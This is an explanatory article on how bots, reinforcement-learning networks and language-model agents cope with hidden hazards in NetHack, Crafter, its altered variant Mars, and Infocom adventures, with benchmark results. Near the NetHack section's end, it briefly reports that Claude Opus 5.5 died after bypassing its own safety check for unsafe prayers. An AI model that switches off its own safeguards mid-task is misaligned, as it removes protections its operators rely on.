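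The causes of death are inconclusive. In up to 12,288 games, AutoAscend lost 264 characters, about 2 per cent, to an angry god or food poisoning. The third-placed neural entry lost 1,178 to the same causes and another 127 to choking on food. However, the fourth-placed rule-based entry lost 1,245 to an angry god or food poisoning, and RAPH lost only 158. RAPH also appears to have ended many games early, which gave its characters less time to make these mistakes.

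AutoAscend did not always escape the dangers its rules covered. Its characters fainted from hunger in 93 per cent of games, partly because the third rule had them pray only after fainting. About a third of its deaths happened while the character was unconscious from hunger.

### Learning from recorded games

One way to test the first explanation is to give a network some of the same know-how. In *imitation learning*, a network learns from recorded games to predict the player's next action, so it can learn to avoid a danger without dying from it. By 2020 one public server held recordings of more than five million human games, and *Dungeons and Data* made a large collection of NetHack games available for this kind of training.

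In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) used AutoAscend as the teacher. They changed its code to record each action along with the strategy it was following, such as exploring or fighting. They then tested networks that first chose a strategy and then an action, tried better network designs, and combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

Their best network had a median score 127 per cent higher than earlier fully neural programs when it learned only from recordings. When it could also practise in the game, it beat earlier programs of that kind by 25 per cent. Scaling up the training alone did not close the gap with the best rule-based bots, let alone top human players. They put the gap in the 2021 challenge at more than fourfold, while Hambro and colleagues put it at nearly threefold. The difference may depend on whether RAPH counts as a neural program.

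These results make it harder to credit AutoAscend's success to know-how alone, since a network trained on the bot's own games still could not match it. But recordings may be a poor way to pass on know-how. AutoAscend keeps track of how old each corpse is and when it last prayed, and neither appears on the screen. If the bot eats one corpse and leaves another that looks the same, a network trained on the recording has to infer the reason or copy the choice without it. Henrich's cooks can follow a recipe they do not understand because they can see all the steps, whereas some of AutoAscend's steps take place in its memory and are not recorded.

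More recent work has returned to learning mainly by practice. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) divides the work between a network that chooses a broad behaviour and others that carry it out for many steps. The researchers trained this system on 30 billion steps, 30 times as many as the 2020 networks. It clearly beat the other learning methods they tested and was still improving when training ended. One version did not learn entirely from scratch, because it also used Motif, a method that adds rewards for game events that a language model rates as promising.

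Most work of this kind uses the Monk, who fights well with bare hands and can get through the early game without learning to put on armour or wield a weapon. The researchers' method also did best with a Ranger and an Archaeologist, but scores were much lower. AutoAscend had to play all the roles, so its median of 5,300 is not directly comparable with a score for Monks alone.

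## NetHack: language models from early deaths to a win

The networks trained in 2020 had to learn from their characters' deaths that old corpses are dangerous. A language model can already know this from its training text, since players have written about NetHack online for decades. At first this knowledge seemed to help very little. In the BALROG tests of late 2024, the best run by any model reached only the third dungeon level. But on 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game.

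*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes a win that may be the first by any language-model agent. Kenny, a blogger, had been trying to get models to play NetHack since at least January 2026.

| Date | Model | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4, in an agent called NetPlay | Ready-made skills to choose from | Stayed on the first levels |
| Late 2024 | o1-preview, in BALROG | Short prompt, memory of 16 observations | 1.57% progression, average of five games |
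| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Harness built by Kenny | Level 10, or 12.56% progression, in its best game |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Harness built by Astra, open book | Won on the third attempt |

The table gives only a rough idea of how fast the models improved, because the harness was different each time and some results are averages while others are best games.

### Dying on the first few levels

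NetPlay used GPT-4 to choose which ready-made skill to use next. Its designers took ideas from AutoAscend, the hand-written bot that won the 2021 challenge, so the agent had some know-how in its software as well as in its model. They also built levels to test particular abilities separately. In ordinary games, NetPlay stayed near the top of the dungeon.

Paglieri and colleagues gave their models less help, though each received a map drawn in text characters as well as the description of its surroundings. Each model played five games. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 1.57 per cent progression. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.58 per cent and GPT-4o 0.37 per cent. Seven other models scored zero in every game.

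These averages come from very few games. GPT-4o's standard error was as large as its average. With five games, this happens only if four score zero, so the fifth must have scored a little under 2 per cent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best single game, when it could also see a picture of the screen. It reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4, which works out at about 2.4 per cent.

The networks of 2020 began with no knowledge of NetHack, but after a billion steps of practice their Monks reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. This was deeper than the language models got when they had knowledge of the game but no practice, although Monks are strong characters and the networks' characters had died a great many times during practice.

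Many of the language models' failures had nothing to do with hidden hazards. Good players fight in corridors so that monsters cannot surround them, but the models often ended up cornered. Paglieri and colleagues also tested them on MiniHack, a set of small tasks built from parts of NetHack. No model solved any of the puzzles that involve pushing four boulders onto four fountains, or completed a quest that required using an item, such as a wand of cold, to cross a river of lava. An agent with these weaknesses will usually die before it meets the rarer dangers, so its early deaths are weak evidence of whether it knows how to avoid them.

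### Five questions about fatal mistakes

To find out what the models knew, Paglieri and colleagues asked seven of them about five mistakes that new players tend to make:

1. Eating rotten food can cause blindness, hallucinations or death.
2. Eating too much can make the character choke to death.
3. Climbing the stairs on level 1 ends the game.
4. Using a wand of invisibility on a monster makes it harder to fight.
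5. Praying to an angry god brings punishment.

The researchers asked the model about these actions in a conversation outside the game. They graded whether each answer agreed with the NetHack Wiki and whether the model concluded that a player should avoid the action. They then checked whether the model had avoided it in its own games, leaving out cases where the situation never came up.

The table below compares the models' conclusions with their behaviour for the three mistakes that every model had a chance to make. A partly correct conclusion counts as recognising the danger.

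| Mistake | Models that recognised the danger | How many of them made the mistake | Models that did not recognise it | How many of them made the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Eating too much | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Climbing out of the dungeon | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Rotten food is the clearest example of the "knowing-doing" gap. All seven models concluded that a player should avoid it, but five ate it anyway.

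The staircase mistakes came more from ignorance than from failure to act on knowledge. Six models climbed out of the dungeon, and four of them had not recognised that this was a mistake. The other two, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, had recognised the danger and climbed anyway. GPT-4o mini also recognised it but stayed in the dungeon.

Overeating shows a different failure. The two models that overate had failed to recognise the danger when asked about it, while none of the four that recognised it overate. Advice in the prompt therefore does not seem to have made up for what the two had not learned in training.

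The other two situations rarely came up. Llama 3.1 70B, another Meta model, made a monster invisible and prayed to an angry god, although it had concluded that a player should do neither. GPT-4o avoided praying to an angry god.

Across all five questions, the models made the mistake in 9 of the 17 cases where they had recognised the danger, and in 6 of the 7 where they had not. Recognising the danger seems to have helped, but it was far from enough. The numbers are small, and Llama 3.1 70B made a third of the mistakes.

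### Why a model may not use what it knows

Part of the explanation may be that a question about the consequences of eating rotten food already mentions the danger, so the model only has to recall what follows. In a game, the model may see that its character is hungry and that there is a corpse on the floor, but it has to recall without a reminder that corpses can rot.

The harness may also have left the models without information they needed. NetHack does not show a corpse's age on the screen, and BALROG's harness kept only the last 16 observations, so a model that came across a corpse from an earlier fight might have had no way to tell whether it was safe to eat. Some of the deaths from rotten food may therefore have been failures of memory. The same explanation does not apply to the staircase, since NetHack always displays the number of the current level.

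Another possibility is that most of the models had too little time to think. They had to reply with an action straight away, whereas o1-preview reasoned first and got the best average. But o1-mini, a smaller model that also reasons before answering, averaged only 0.36 per cent, about the same as GPT-4o. Neither o1 model took the questionnaire, so the tests cannot show whether reasoning narrows the gap. Paglieri and colleagues mention limited computation and trouble retrieving relevant knowledge as possible causes of the models' failures on complex tasks, and suggest that better memory or reinforcement learning might help close the gap.

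Even a model that nearly always applies its knowledge can die from a lapse, because a game tests the same knowledge many times. A model that avoids a fatal mistake 99.9 per cent of the time will probably still make it at least once in 1,000 opportunities. A written test would have to repeat the same question thousands of times, in many different situations, to detect an error rate that low.

People have similar trouble. In a January 2026 post, Kenny admitted to playing NetHack on and off for years without winning and finding many inventive ways to die, though the game's guides were freely available throughout.

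### Level 10 in January 2026

Kenny went back to NetHack, wondering whether newer models could do better, and tried several in a new harness built for the project. GPT-5.2 had the best game, reaching level 10 and a BALROG progression of 12.56 per cent. By that measure, roughly one in eight human players who got that far went on to win.

The fairest comparison with 2024 is between the best games. The best score rose from about 2.4 per cent in 2024 to 12.56 per cent, roughly a fivefold improvement in a little over a year, though part of it may be due to Kenny's harness.

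The measure can also overrate an agent that hurries downstairs. Most people who reach level 10 have strengthened their character on the way, and their chances of winning reflect this. An agent that runs straight there gets the same credit with a much weaker character, so GPT-5.2's chance of winning from level 10 may have been well below one in eight. In September, Kenny recalled watching the January models struggle.

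After this experience, Kenny was convinced that a model would win only if someone painstakingly built a perfect harness that presented the game in the right way and supplied the right information at each point.

### How Astra won

OpenAI began releasing GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Willison, 2026), and the model won NetHack eighteen days later. It played version 3.6.7 on Hardfought, a public server, as a dwarven Valkyrie called CodexDelver. The winning game lasted 37,140 turns, and the server's record of it is public. Astra had come close to winning on its first attempt, according to Kenny, and succeeded on its third.

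This time Astra built the harness, and Kenny did not write or read any of its code. The harness showed Astra the game's text screen with some of the information organised, and short programs handled tedious tasks.

Astra could also send several actions at once, which saves a lot of time in a game with tens of thousands of turns but can be fatal if something goes wrong halfway through. Human players who race through NetHack face the same problem. In the NetHack Wiki guide *How to win really fast*, Luxidream warns that fast players easily miss messages and recommends setting the game to stop at any that might mean the end of the run, such as those for turning to stone, drowning or fainting. Astra's harness also had precautions against carrying on blindly.

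The harness used files for memory instead of one very long conversation, possibly to save money. According to Willison, Astra costs $10 for every million tokens it reads, and the record of a single human game can exceed 700,000 tokens. Re-reading a record of that length before each of 10,000 decisions would cost about $70,000 at the list price. With files, an agent can read only the notes it needs. Files are also useful for recording facts that the screen does not show, such as the turn on which the character last prayed.

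Kenny calls the test "open book", and the material available to the agent included NetHack's source code. The code contains every rule of the game, which makes it unusually good protection against hidden hazards. Rare dangers are as easy to find there as common ones, and rules that defy common sense are as clear as any others. The code also shows the cause and timing of delayed dangers, so the agent doesn't have to work backwards from a death. But the agent still has to look in the right place, and the code does not explain how to plan a game, such as when a character is strong enough to go deeper.

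Human players read the code too. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, call reading it practically a rite of passage for enthusiasts. Astra therefore had no more help than a dedicated player might seek out, but it was not playing from scratch.

### An easy character and a small sample

Astra had an advantage because it played a dwarven Valkyrie. Luxidream describes the character's starting abilities as virtually unequalled, and Valkyries were also among AutoAscend's best characters in 2021. A Tourist would have been a much harder test, especially early on.

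Ryan and colleagues describe the victories of bots and AI agents so far, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that depended on lucky dungeons and roles suited to beginners. They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company that has built its own system for beating NetHack, so they have an interest in the comparison. But they are right that nobody can judge Astra's reliability from one win. One success in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 90 per cent.

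Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation. A player who won about 1 per cent of games, as people on public servers do, would have about a 3 per cent chance of winning at least once in three games. Astra's near miss on the first attempt also counts against the third game being a fluke. Luck would be a more likely explanation if many other people had tried the same thing with Astra, failed and not written about it.

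The winning game lasted 37,140 turns, which is further evidence. If every turn carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, that risk would have to be below about one in 54,000 for the character to have even odds of surviving that long. The real requirement is less strict because many turns in NetHack are uneventful, but an agent that ate rotten food as readily as GPT-4o did could hardly have lasted the whole game.

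### What changed between January and September

Kenny's two tests differed in both the model and the harness, so they cannot show how much each contributed. The two are also hard to separate because Astra wrote its own harness, and a better model can write better tools and then use them more reliably.

Knowledge of the basic dangers was probably not the main change. GPT-4o answered all five of BALROG's questions correctly in 2024 but still died on the first few levels. Knowledge matters more as an agent gets deeper. To win, an agent needs to know how to get past Medusa, which is irrelevant if it dies on level 3. The source code could therefore have made a large difference late in the game, even if it would have been nearly useless to the 2024 models.

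Memory and tools may have helped the models act on what they knew. Once a rule is written into a helper program, the program applies it every time it runs, so the model doesn't have to remember it. An agent that writes programs to play NetHack resembles the people who wrote AutoAscend in this respect. These safeguards protect the agent only if it leaves them on. In one game, Claude Opus 5.5 died after bypassing its own check for unsafe prayers.

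Planning must also have improved. The models of 2024 could not plan well enough to push four boulders into place, and for most of a winning game the goal is thousands of turns away.

Evidence from other games suggests that models had become better players in general. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) found that the leading models won more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. Months earlier, leading models could barely win at all. Slay the Spire is a card game in which death ends the run, as in NetHack. But people have written plenty of advice about it too, so the improvement could come from better reasoning, better use of existing know-how, or both.

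The harness can also greatly affect a single model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of new games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Two further tests would help separate the effects of the model and the harness in NetHack. The first would run GPT-5.2 in the harness that Astra built. If it got much deeper than level 10, a good part of the improvement would be due to the harness. The second would run Astra in Kenny's harness from January. If it won, a good part of the improvement would be due to the model. Each test would need many games, since a single character can die early through bad luck.

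Kenny drew a narrower lesson, which the evidence supports better. A person did not need to build the perfect harness by hand after all.

### Winning without the book

Nobody appears to have published a run in which Astra plays NetHack without the source code or other guides, so their effect on its success is unknown.

The number of attempts gives some idea of where Astra's know-how came from. Two failed games can reveal at most a couple of hazards by killing the character, even if the agent keeps its notes from one game to the next, and NetHack has far more fatal hazards. Astra must have avoided most of them by knowing about them from training, reading about them, or playing cautiously enough not to need to know. The networks of 2020 had no such help and came nowhere near a win, even with far more practice.

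This makes the win weak evidence against Henrich's claim that newcomers depend on what others have learned. If anything, it shows how quickly a capable newcomer can do well with good information. The information was also better than any Burke and Wills could have received. The Yandruwandha could teach people how to prepare nardoo, and NetHack players can get roughly that kind of help from a wiki. The source code is more like a complete account of how every plant at Cooper's Creek affects the body. A player who works out a safe method from the code relies more on intelligence than on inherited know-how, but can do so only because someone has supplied a full description of the world.

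Even a closed-book win might only mean that Astra remembered enough of the wiki from its training. A more informative experiment would also change some of the game's rules without telling the agent. For instance, lizard corpses might rot and zombie corpses might be safe to eat. A few things Astra learned in training would then be wrong, and it would have to notice this during play, before the mistakes killed it.

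## Crafter: learning by trial, from a paper, and with the rules changed

Researchers have run an experiment much like the one suggested for NetHack in a smaller game called Crafter. They changed the rules so that common sense would mislead the player, then tested agents with and without a written description of the new rules. Other agents have learned Crafter from scratch or by reading the paper that introduced it, so we can compare all these ways of learning in one game.

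*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simple two-dimensional building and survival game similar to Minecraft. Every game has a new map of 64 by 64 squares, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player sees an area nine squares wide and seven high, and chooses one of 17 actions at each step. The game ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps.

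The player has to eat, drink and sleep, and starts to lose health if food, water or rest runs out. Zombies roam the grassland and become more numerous at night, when the player also sees less, so sleeping without shelter is dangerous. Caves can provide shelter, but skeletons live in them and shoot arrows. Walking into lava is fatal.

Most of these dangers are not hidden, since people already know that lava kills. Hafner describes Crafter's worlds as complex products of simple rules, and contrasts the game with NetHack, where players need to know many separate facts. Many mistakes also do little harm. A player who tries to make a tool without the right materials only wastes a step. In its original form, Crafter mainly tests how well an agent learns the workings of a world while staying alive.

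Players try to unlock 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and stone requires a wooden pickaxe made at a table. To eat a plant, a player has to grow a sapling and protect it for many hundreds of steps. A player earns one point of reward the first time they unlock each achievement in a game, and gains or loses a tenth of a point for each point of health gained or lost. The best possible reward is about 22.

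Five human experts played 100 games between them and averaged 14.3. They unlocked everything in only five games, mined a diamond in 12 and ate a plant in eight. The experts had read the instructions and practised for several hours, so even the human figure does not measure learning from scratch.

### Why rare achievements weigh heavily

Besides the reward, Hafner defined a score that favours agents with a wide range of abilities. If sᵢ is the percentage of games in which an agent unlocks achievement i, and N is the number of achievements, the score is

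S = exp[(1/N) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1.

The score is a geometric mean of the success rates. The formula adds 1 to each rate before averaging and subtracts 1 afterwards, so a single zero does not make the score zero.

Suppose there were only two achievements, and an agent collected wood in 90 per cent of games but never found a diamond. Its score would be √(91 × 1) − 1, or about 8.5 per cent. If it collected wood in 95 per cent of games, the score would rise only to 8.8 per cent. If it still collected wood in 90 per cent of games but found a diamond in 1 per cent, the score would rise to 12.5 per cent.

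An agent that always unlocks the same 11 of Crafter's 22 achievements scores about 9 per cent. An agent that unlocks each of the 22 in half its games scores 50 per cent, although it also averages 11 achievements per game. The score therefore reflects the range of achievements an agent can unlock much more than the number it unlocks in a typical game.

Hafner limited each learning program to one million steps, arguing that a larger limit would turn the test into a comparison of computing power. A game lasts at most 10,000 steps, so each program played at least 100 games. The best of the original programs, DreamerV2, scored 10.0 per cent with an average reward of 9.0. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, scored 4.6 per cent with a reward of 4.2, and choosing actions at random scored 1.6 per cent with a reward of 2.1. None of the programs collected iron.

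Hafner also trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, which amounts to at least 5,000 lives. By then it sometimes made iron tools. It had also learned to dig caves and close the entrances with stones, which kept zombies out at night, and it sometimes grew saplings in plantations and defended them. It worked out these small pieces of local know-how without being told, though it had thousands of lives to do it.

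### Reading the paper instead of practising

In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) tried giving a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, the know-how in advance, using Hafner's paper as the guide.

Their system, also called SPRING, first used a language model to read the paper a paragraph at a time and discard the paragraphs it judged unhelpful to a player. The model then answered four questions about the rest, covering helpful information, things to seek or avoid, the game's objectives, and the available actions with their requirements. The answers, with duplicates removed, became the guide that GPT-4 read during play.

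At each step, GPT-4 also received a written description of the last two screens, with details such as the distance to the nearest cow. It then answered nine questions. The early ones were about what was nearby and whether the last action had worked, and the later ones were about which tasks mattered most and which actions were possible. The final question was which action was best, and the software carried out the answer. For each question, the model saw only the earlier answers it needed.

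With no practice in the game, GPT-4 averaged a reward of 12.3 and a score of 27.3 per cent over five trials. DreamerV3, the best reinforcement-learning program at the time, reached 11.7 and 14.5 per cent after a million steps. GPT-4 was more than ten times as likely as the learning programs to make a stone pickaxe or collect iron, both of which require a long chain of correct steps that those programs had to find by trial and error.

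GPT-4's score was 88 per cent higher than DreamerV3's, but its reward was only 5 per cent higher, well within the variation between runs. A few rare achievements may have raised the score, because a single lucky success in a set of five games counts as a success rate of 20 per cent. The safer conclusion is that reading the paper was about as useful as a million steps of practice.

Wu and colleagues then varied how much of the paper GPT-4 received.

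| Information from the paper | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Everything SPRING extracted | 12.3 |
| Everything except that a wooden pickaxe requires a table | 9.4 |
| Only the actions and their requirements | 8.2 |
| Nothing | 0.5 |

A list of only the actions and requirements was enough to earn two-thirds of the full reward. The rest of the guide, which included objectives and advice, added about four points.

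Leaving out the table requirement was a small test of whether the agent could learn a missing rule. The wooden pickaxe leads to 11 later achievements, so the omission seriously delayed the agent. GPT-4 tried to make the pickaxe without a table, failed, and tried to make a sword instead. After several more attempts, it guessed what was missing. It could recover because each failed attempt used up only one step. If trying to make a pickaxe without a table had been fatal, the agent would have died several times while guessing this way.

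The agent also never placed a stone, although this is easy to do. Wu and colleagues say this is because the paper does not present placing stones as useful. But in that paper Hafner describes DreamerV2 using stones to block arrows and seal its caves. SPRING may have lost this passage when it condensed the paper. If so, the guide left out one of the few defences in the game that an earlier agent had discovered for itself.

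### A good guide in the wrong hands

The full guide was of little use to GPT-4 when it had to name an action straight away. Its reward fell to 2.4, hardly better than random play. With the nine questions in one long list, it reached 4.3. It would note early on that it needed a pickaxe to mine a stone, then forget this by the time it chose an action. Telling it to think step by step gave 7.3, with large differences between games. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored 3.3 with the full system.

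SPRING's results depended on which version of GPT-4 it used. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2024) report in *AgentKit* that with GPT-4-turbo, a cheaper model, its average reward was only 7.1 and its score fell from 27.3 to 7.7 per cent. They suggest that GPT-4-turbo was worse at spatial reasoning and also more consistent, which made it more likely to get stuck when the guide was wrong. The original GPT-4 may have escaped some of its mistakes partly by behaving erratically.

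Hafner had not written the paper as a manual, and it left out details a player needs, such as the two pieces of wood for a table, the four stones for a furnace, and the damage each weapon does. Wu and Fan's team considered the game practically unsolvable for a newcomer who did not experiment, so their agent kept a list of facts missing from the guide and looked for the answers as it played. In one game, it tried to build a table with one piece of wood, saw that nothing had happened, and concluded that it needed more. It succeeded on the eleventh step and recorded how much wood a table takes.

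This agent averaged a reward of 12.8 over three games, using a mixture of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5. That is close to SPRING's result at a little over half the estimated cost. Its method seems well suited to a guide with gaps, if the agent can recognise what is missing. Because it was about to build a table, it noticed that the paper didn't give the amount of wood needed. A player has no similar prompt to notice that a guide leaves out a hidden hazard.

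### Had GPT-4 seen the game before?

GPT-4 probably learned little about Crafter from Hafner's paper, but the dates alone cannot rule out that it learned something. Wu and colleagues argue that the model could not have known the game from its training, because by their account Crafter came out after the training data ended. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of that data, and Hafner's paper is from the same month, so there is little or no gap.

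GPT-4's reward of 0.5 without any help from the paper is better evidence that it did not already know the game well. However, random play earned 2.1, so ignorance of the rules cannot be the whole explanation. The list of permitted actions appears to have come from the paper too, and the software chose a default action whenever it could not match GPT-4's answer to one on the list. An agent that did not know the names of its actions would do badly however well it understood the game.

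Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, ran a test without this problem. They gave a later version of GPT-4 the lists of actions and achievements but none of the rules, and it averaged a reward of 7.7. Adding the rules raised the average only to 7.9. GPT-4 also correctly answered 81 per cent of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter.

The later model's training data may have included text about Crafter, so its results can't establish what the earlier model had learned. But even a model trained on nothing about Crafter would have been trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft, where players also cut down trees, build a table and make a pickaxe. SPRING is therefore best understood as a test of using a written guide to play a new version of a familiar game. GPT-4 had never played Crafter, but unlike DreamerV3, it was not learning from scratch.

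### A million steps, then twenty billion

SPRING's comparison with reinforcement learning also depended on the limit of a million steps, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the final version of their paper. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter as Craftax-Classic, which runs up to 250 times as fast. PPO averaged 90 per cent of the best possible reward there with a billion steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics chip. In the original game, PPO had reached 19 per cent after a million steps.

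Methods that learn from less practice have also improved. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) presents a program that learns a model of the game as it plays and reached 67.4 per cent of the best reward after a million steps, slightly above the human experts. Wizwand's *Environment Interaction on Craftax 1M environment interactions classic*, a table of published results, lists an agent called ITC at 72.5 per cent in May 2026.

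| Player | Help beforehand | Practice | Share of best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with SPRING, 2023 | Hafner's paper | None | 56% |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | None | 1 million steps | 53% |
| Human experts, 2021 | Instructions | Several hours | 65% |
| World-model program, 2025 | None | 1 million steps | 67% |
| ITC, 2026 | None | 1 million steps | 72% |
| PPO in Craftax-Classic, 2024 | None | 1 billion steps | 90% |

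The human experts still scored highest by Hafner's formula, with 50.5 per cent against 35.6 for ITC. They unlocked every achievement at least occasionally, whereas the learning programs tended to unlock a narrower range reliably.

Matthews and colleagues also introduced Craftax, a harder game that combines Crafter with elements of NetHack. It has 67 achievements, and the player has to descend through a dungeon and defeat a final enemy on level 8. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, September 2026) described an agent that learned this game from scratch, using PPO and a network with a form of memory. After 20 billion steps, it earned 71 per cent of the maximum return (the total reward in a game). It made armour, learned to cast fireballs and fought its way down to level 6.

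A game of Craftax lasts at most 100,000 steps, so 20 billion steps amount to at least 200,000 lives, and probably many more, because an untrained agent tends to die early. Over 200,000 lives, an agent would have a 95 per cent chance of dying at least once from a hazard that kills in one life in 66,000. A person taking one action every second would need more than 630 years to play 20 billion steps.

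Cornelisse also measured how much of the game an agent could discover by luck. An untrained network played 1,000 games of up to 10,000 steps and never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements. It entered the dungeon in about 0.4 per cent of games. Learning the easier achievements allowed the agent to reach others, and it gradually moved deeper.

This agent had no written guide, but unlike Burke and Wills, it had rewards that gave it some direction. Craftax's designers chose the achievements, and several are steps a player must take to reach later ones. An agent rewarded for making a pickaxe learns that pickaxes are worth making long before it finds out what they are for.

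### Mars: when common sense misleads

Tang and colleagues altered Crafter so that agents could not rely on what they already knew. Their version, Mars, can generate many different worlds by changing three kinds of rule.

- *Terrain* rules determine where things are and what happens to someone who walks on them. Lava may be safe, and ground that looks harmless may kill.
- *Survival* rules determine what animals, monsters, food and drink do. Cows may attack, zombies may be good to eat, and a ripe plant may make the player hungrier.
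- *Crafting* rules determine what materials the player gets and what they are for. Mining stone may produce diamonds, and a table may cost two diamonds instead of wood.

Many of these changes are unintuitive hazards. In one world, the player could drink water only while carrying a sapling, and a player who did not discover this would die of thirst even with water nearby.

The researchers also made sure that every world was playable. Each world contains only things already in Crafter, every achievement is possible, and there are enough materials to unlock them all. If something lowers the player's health, something else must restore it. A clever player could use these guarantees to make predictions. For example, Tang and colleagues suggest that an agent that finds lava harmless might suspect that water is dangerous.

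Mars tested agents in seven altered worlds and ordinary Crafter. DreamerV3 trained separately in each world for a million steps and then played 20 test games. The language-model agents all used GPT-4, received text descriptions of their surroundings, and played nine test games in each world. Their prompt included a warning that some rules differed from Minecraft's. That warning makes Mars somewhat easier than the proposed NetHack experiment, which would give none.

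One agent, ReAct, reasoned in writing before it acted and remembered only the recent past. Another, Skill Library, played five practice games and saved plans that had worked. A third, Induction from Reflection, also played five practice games, but after each small task it had to write down any rules it had inferred. The table gives their average rewards and those of a copy of DreamerV3 that had trained only in ordinary Crafter.

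| Rules changed | DreamerV3, trained in this world | DreamerV3, trained in Crafter | ReAct | Skill Library | Induction from Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Terrain | 9.3 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Survival | 8.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Crafting | 8.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Terrain and crafting | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
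| Survival and crafting | 9.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| All three | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

With all three kinds of rule changed, the language-model agents scored almost nothing. The copy of DreamerV3 that had trained only in Crafter did little better. DreamerV3 did best when it trained in the altered worlds, but that took at least 100 lives in each one.

Changing only the survival rules lowered ReAct's reward surprisingly little, from 7.7 to 6.4, whereas changing the crafting rules lowered it to 5.0. This may partly be because a player keeps the points for achievements unlocked before dying, so an agent can earn a respectable reward and still be killed by a hidden hazard. A low reward in the crafting worlds may only mean that the agent spent its time looking for materials in the wrong places.

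The differences between worlds also need some caution, because the researchers tested only one world for each combination of rule changes. DreamerV3 earned more with both survival and crafting rules changed than with either changed alone, so that particular world was probably easy in some respects. With only nine games per agent, many of the smaller differences between the language-model agents could be due to chance.

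### What the agents failed to notice

The researchers compared the rules Induction from Reflection wrote down with the real ones. After five practice games, at most 68 per cent of its rules were correct, and they covered at most 28 per cent of the rules it should have found.

GPT-4 sometimes failed to try the action that would have revealed a rule. In one world, a player could mine diamonds by hand and receive coal. The model assumed that diamonds required an iron pickaxe, so it left them alone until it mined one by accident. It received coal but still wrote down that mining a diamond yields a diamond, as it had expected.

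In the world where drinking required a sapling, the agent kept trying to drink without one. Its water level was down to 1 out of 9 and its health to 3. It correctly noted that another attempt would probably have no effect but did not work out why. Like Wills with the nardoo, it had no particular reason to suspect the real cause.

Skill Library had a different weakness. In a world where wood came from grass, it planned to cut down a tree but apparently mined some grass by accident and received wood. It then saved "mine the tree" as a successful way to get wood and reused the mistake in later games. A person who copies a successful neighbour can pick up useless steps in the same way, but most useless steps do less harm than a plan aimed at the wrong object.

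The agent did not always act on a rule, even when it had the rule right. In one case, GPT-4 recognised that a table required two diamonds, then made a new plan that began with gathering more wood. BALROG found the same gap between knowing and doing in NetHack, but here the model had learned the rule during play instead of in training.

Skilled human players adapted far better. Tang and colleagues invited people who were already good at Crafter to play the seven worlds, and after five games they earned rewards of 16 to 18. The agents with practice games had also played five times, so having too few games cannot explain why they did so much worse. The human players did better with the changed rules than Hafner's experts had done with the original ones, though these were different people and Tang's players may have been more experienced.

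The players' success is evidence that capable newcomers can quickly replace misleading know-how without a guide. But the conditions were favourable. The players knew the game's controls and goals and had five lives. Most of the effects they had to discover also appear immediately after an action, whereas nardoo and manioc cause harm slowly.

The GPT-4 results are from early 2024, and current models would probably do better, given how much models have improved at NetHack since. There seem to be no published Mars results for newer models.

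### The right rules and the wrong ones

Tang and colleagues also gave ReAct the true rules of a world in its prompt. In ordinary Crafter, this raised its reward only from 7.7 to 7.9. In the world with changed survival and crafting rules, where common sense was less useful, the reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9, and the score by Hafner's formula rose from 1.3 to 9.2 per cent.

This comparison separates not knowing the rules from having trouble acting on them, two causes of failure that are hard to tell apart in NetHack. GPT-4 gained 3.4 points when the prompt included the rules, so ignorance of them explains at least that much of its shortfall. It still fell three points short of its reward in ordinary Crafter with the rules supplied. Some of that gap may reflect a world that was harder to play, and some probably comes from the model's difficulty in acting on rules that contradict what it expects.

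The researchers also gave ReAct the rules of ordinary Crafter in the altered worlds, where many of those rules were false. This made little difference when only terrain or survival had changed, but when the crafting rules had changed, the reward fell from 5.0 to 1.8. An agent that trusted the old rules would keep looking for wood in the trees, while one with no guide had some reason to experiment.

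## Infocom text adventures with and without hint booklets

Players in Mars usually saw the effect of an action at once, but in the text adventures that the American company Infocom published in the 1980s, the effect of a mistake may appear hours later. The player reads a description of a place, types a short command such as "open window", and reads what happens. The challenge is mostly in puzzles, many of which require an object from somewhere else. A player can leave such an object behind or use it up, and the game continues as normal. Players call this state "walking dead" because the character is still alive but can no longer win.

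Even people who enjoyed Infocom's games often gave up on them. According to *Hitchhiking the Galaxy Infocom-Style* (2013), the company's developers have often said that most buyers never finished most of the games they bought.

### The dog and the cheese sandwich

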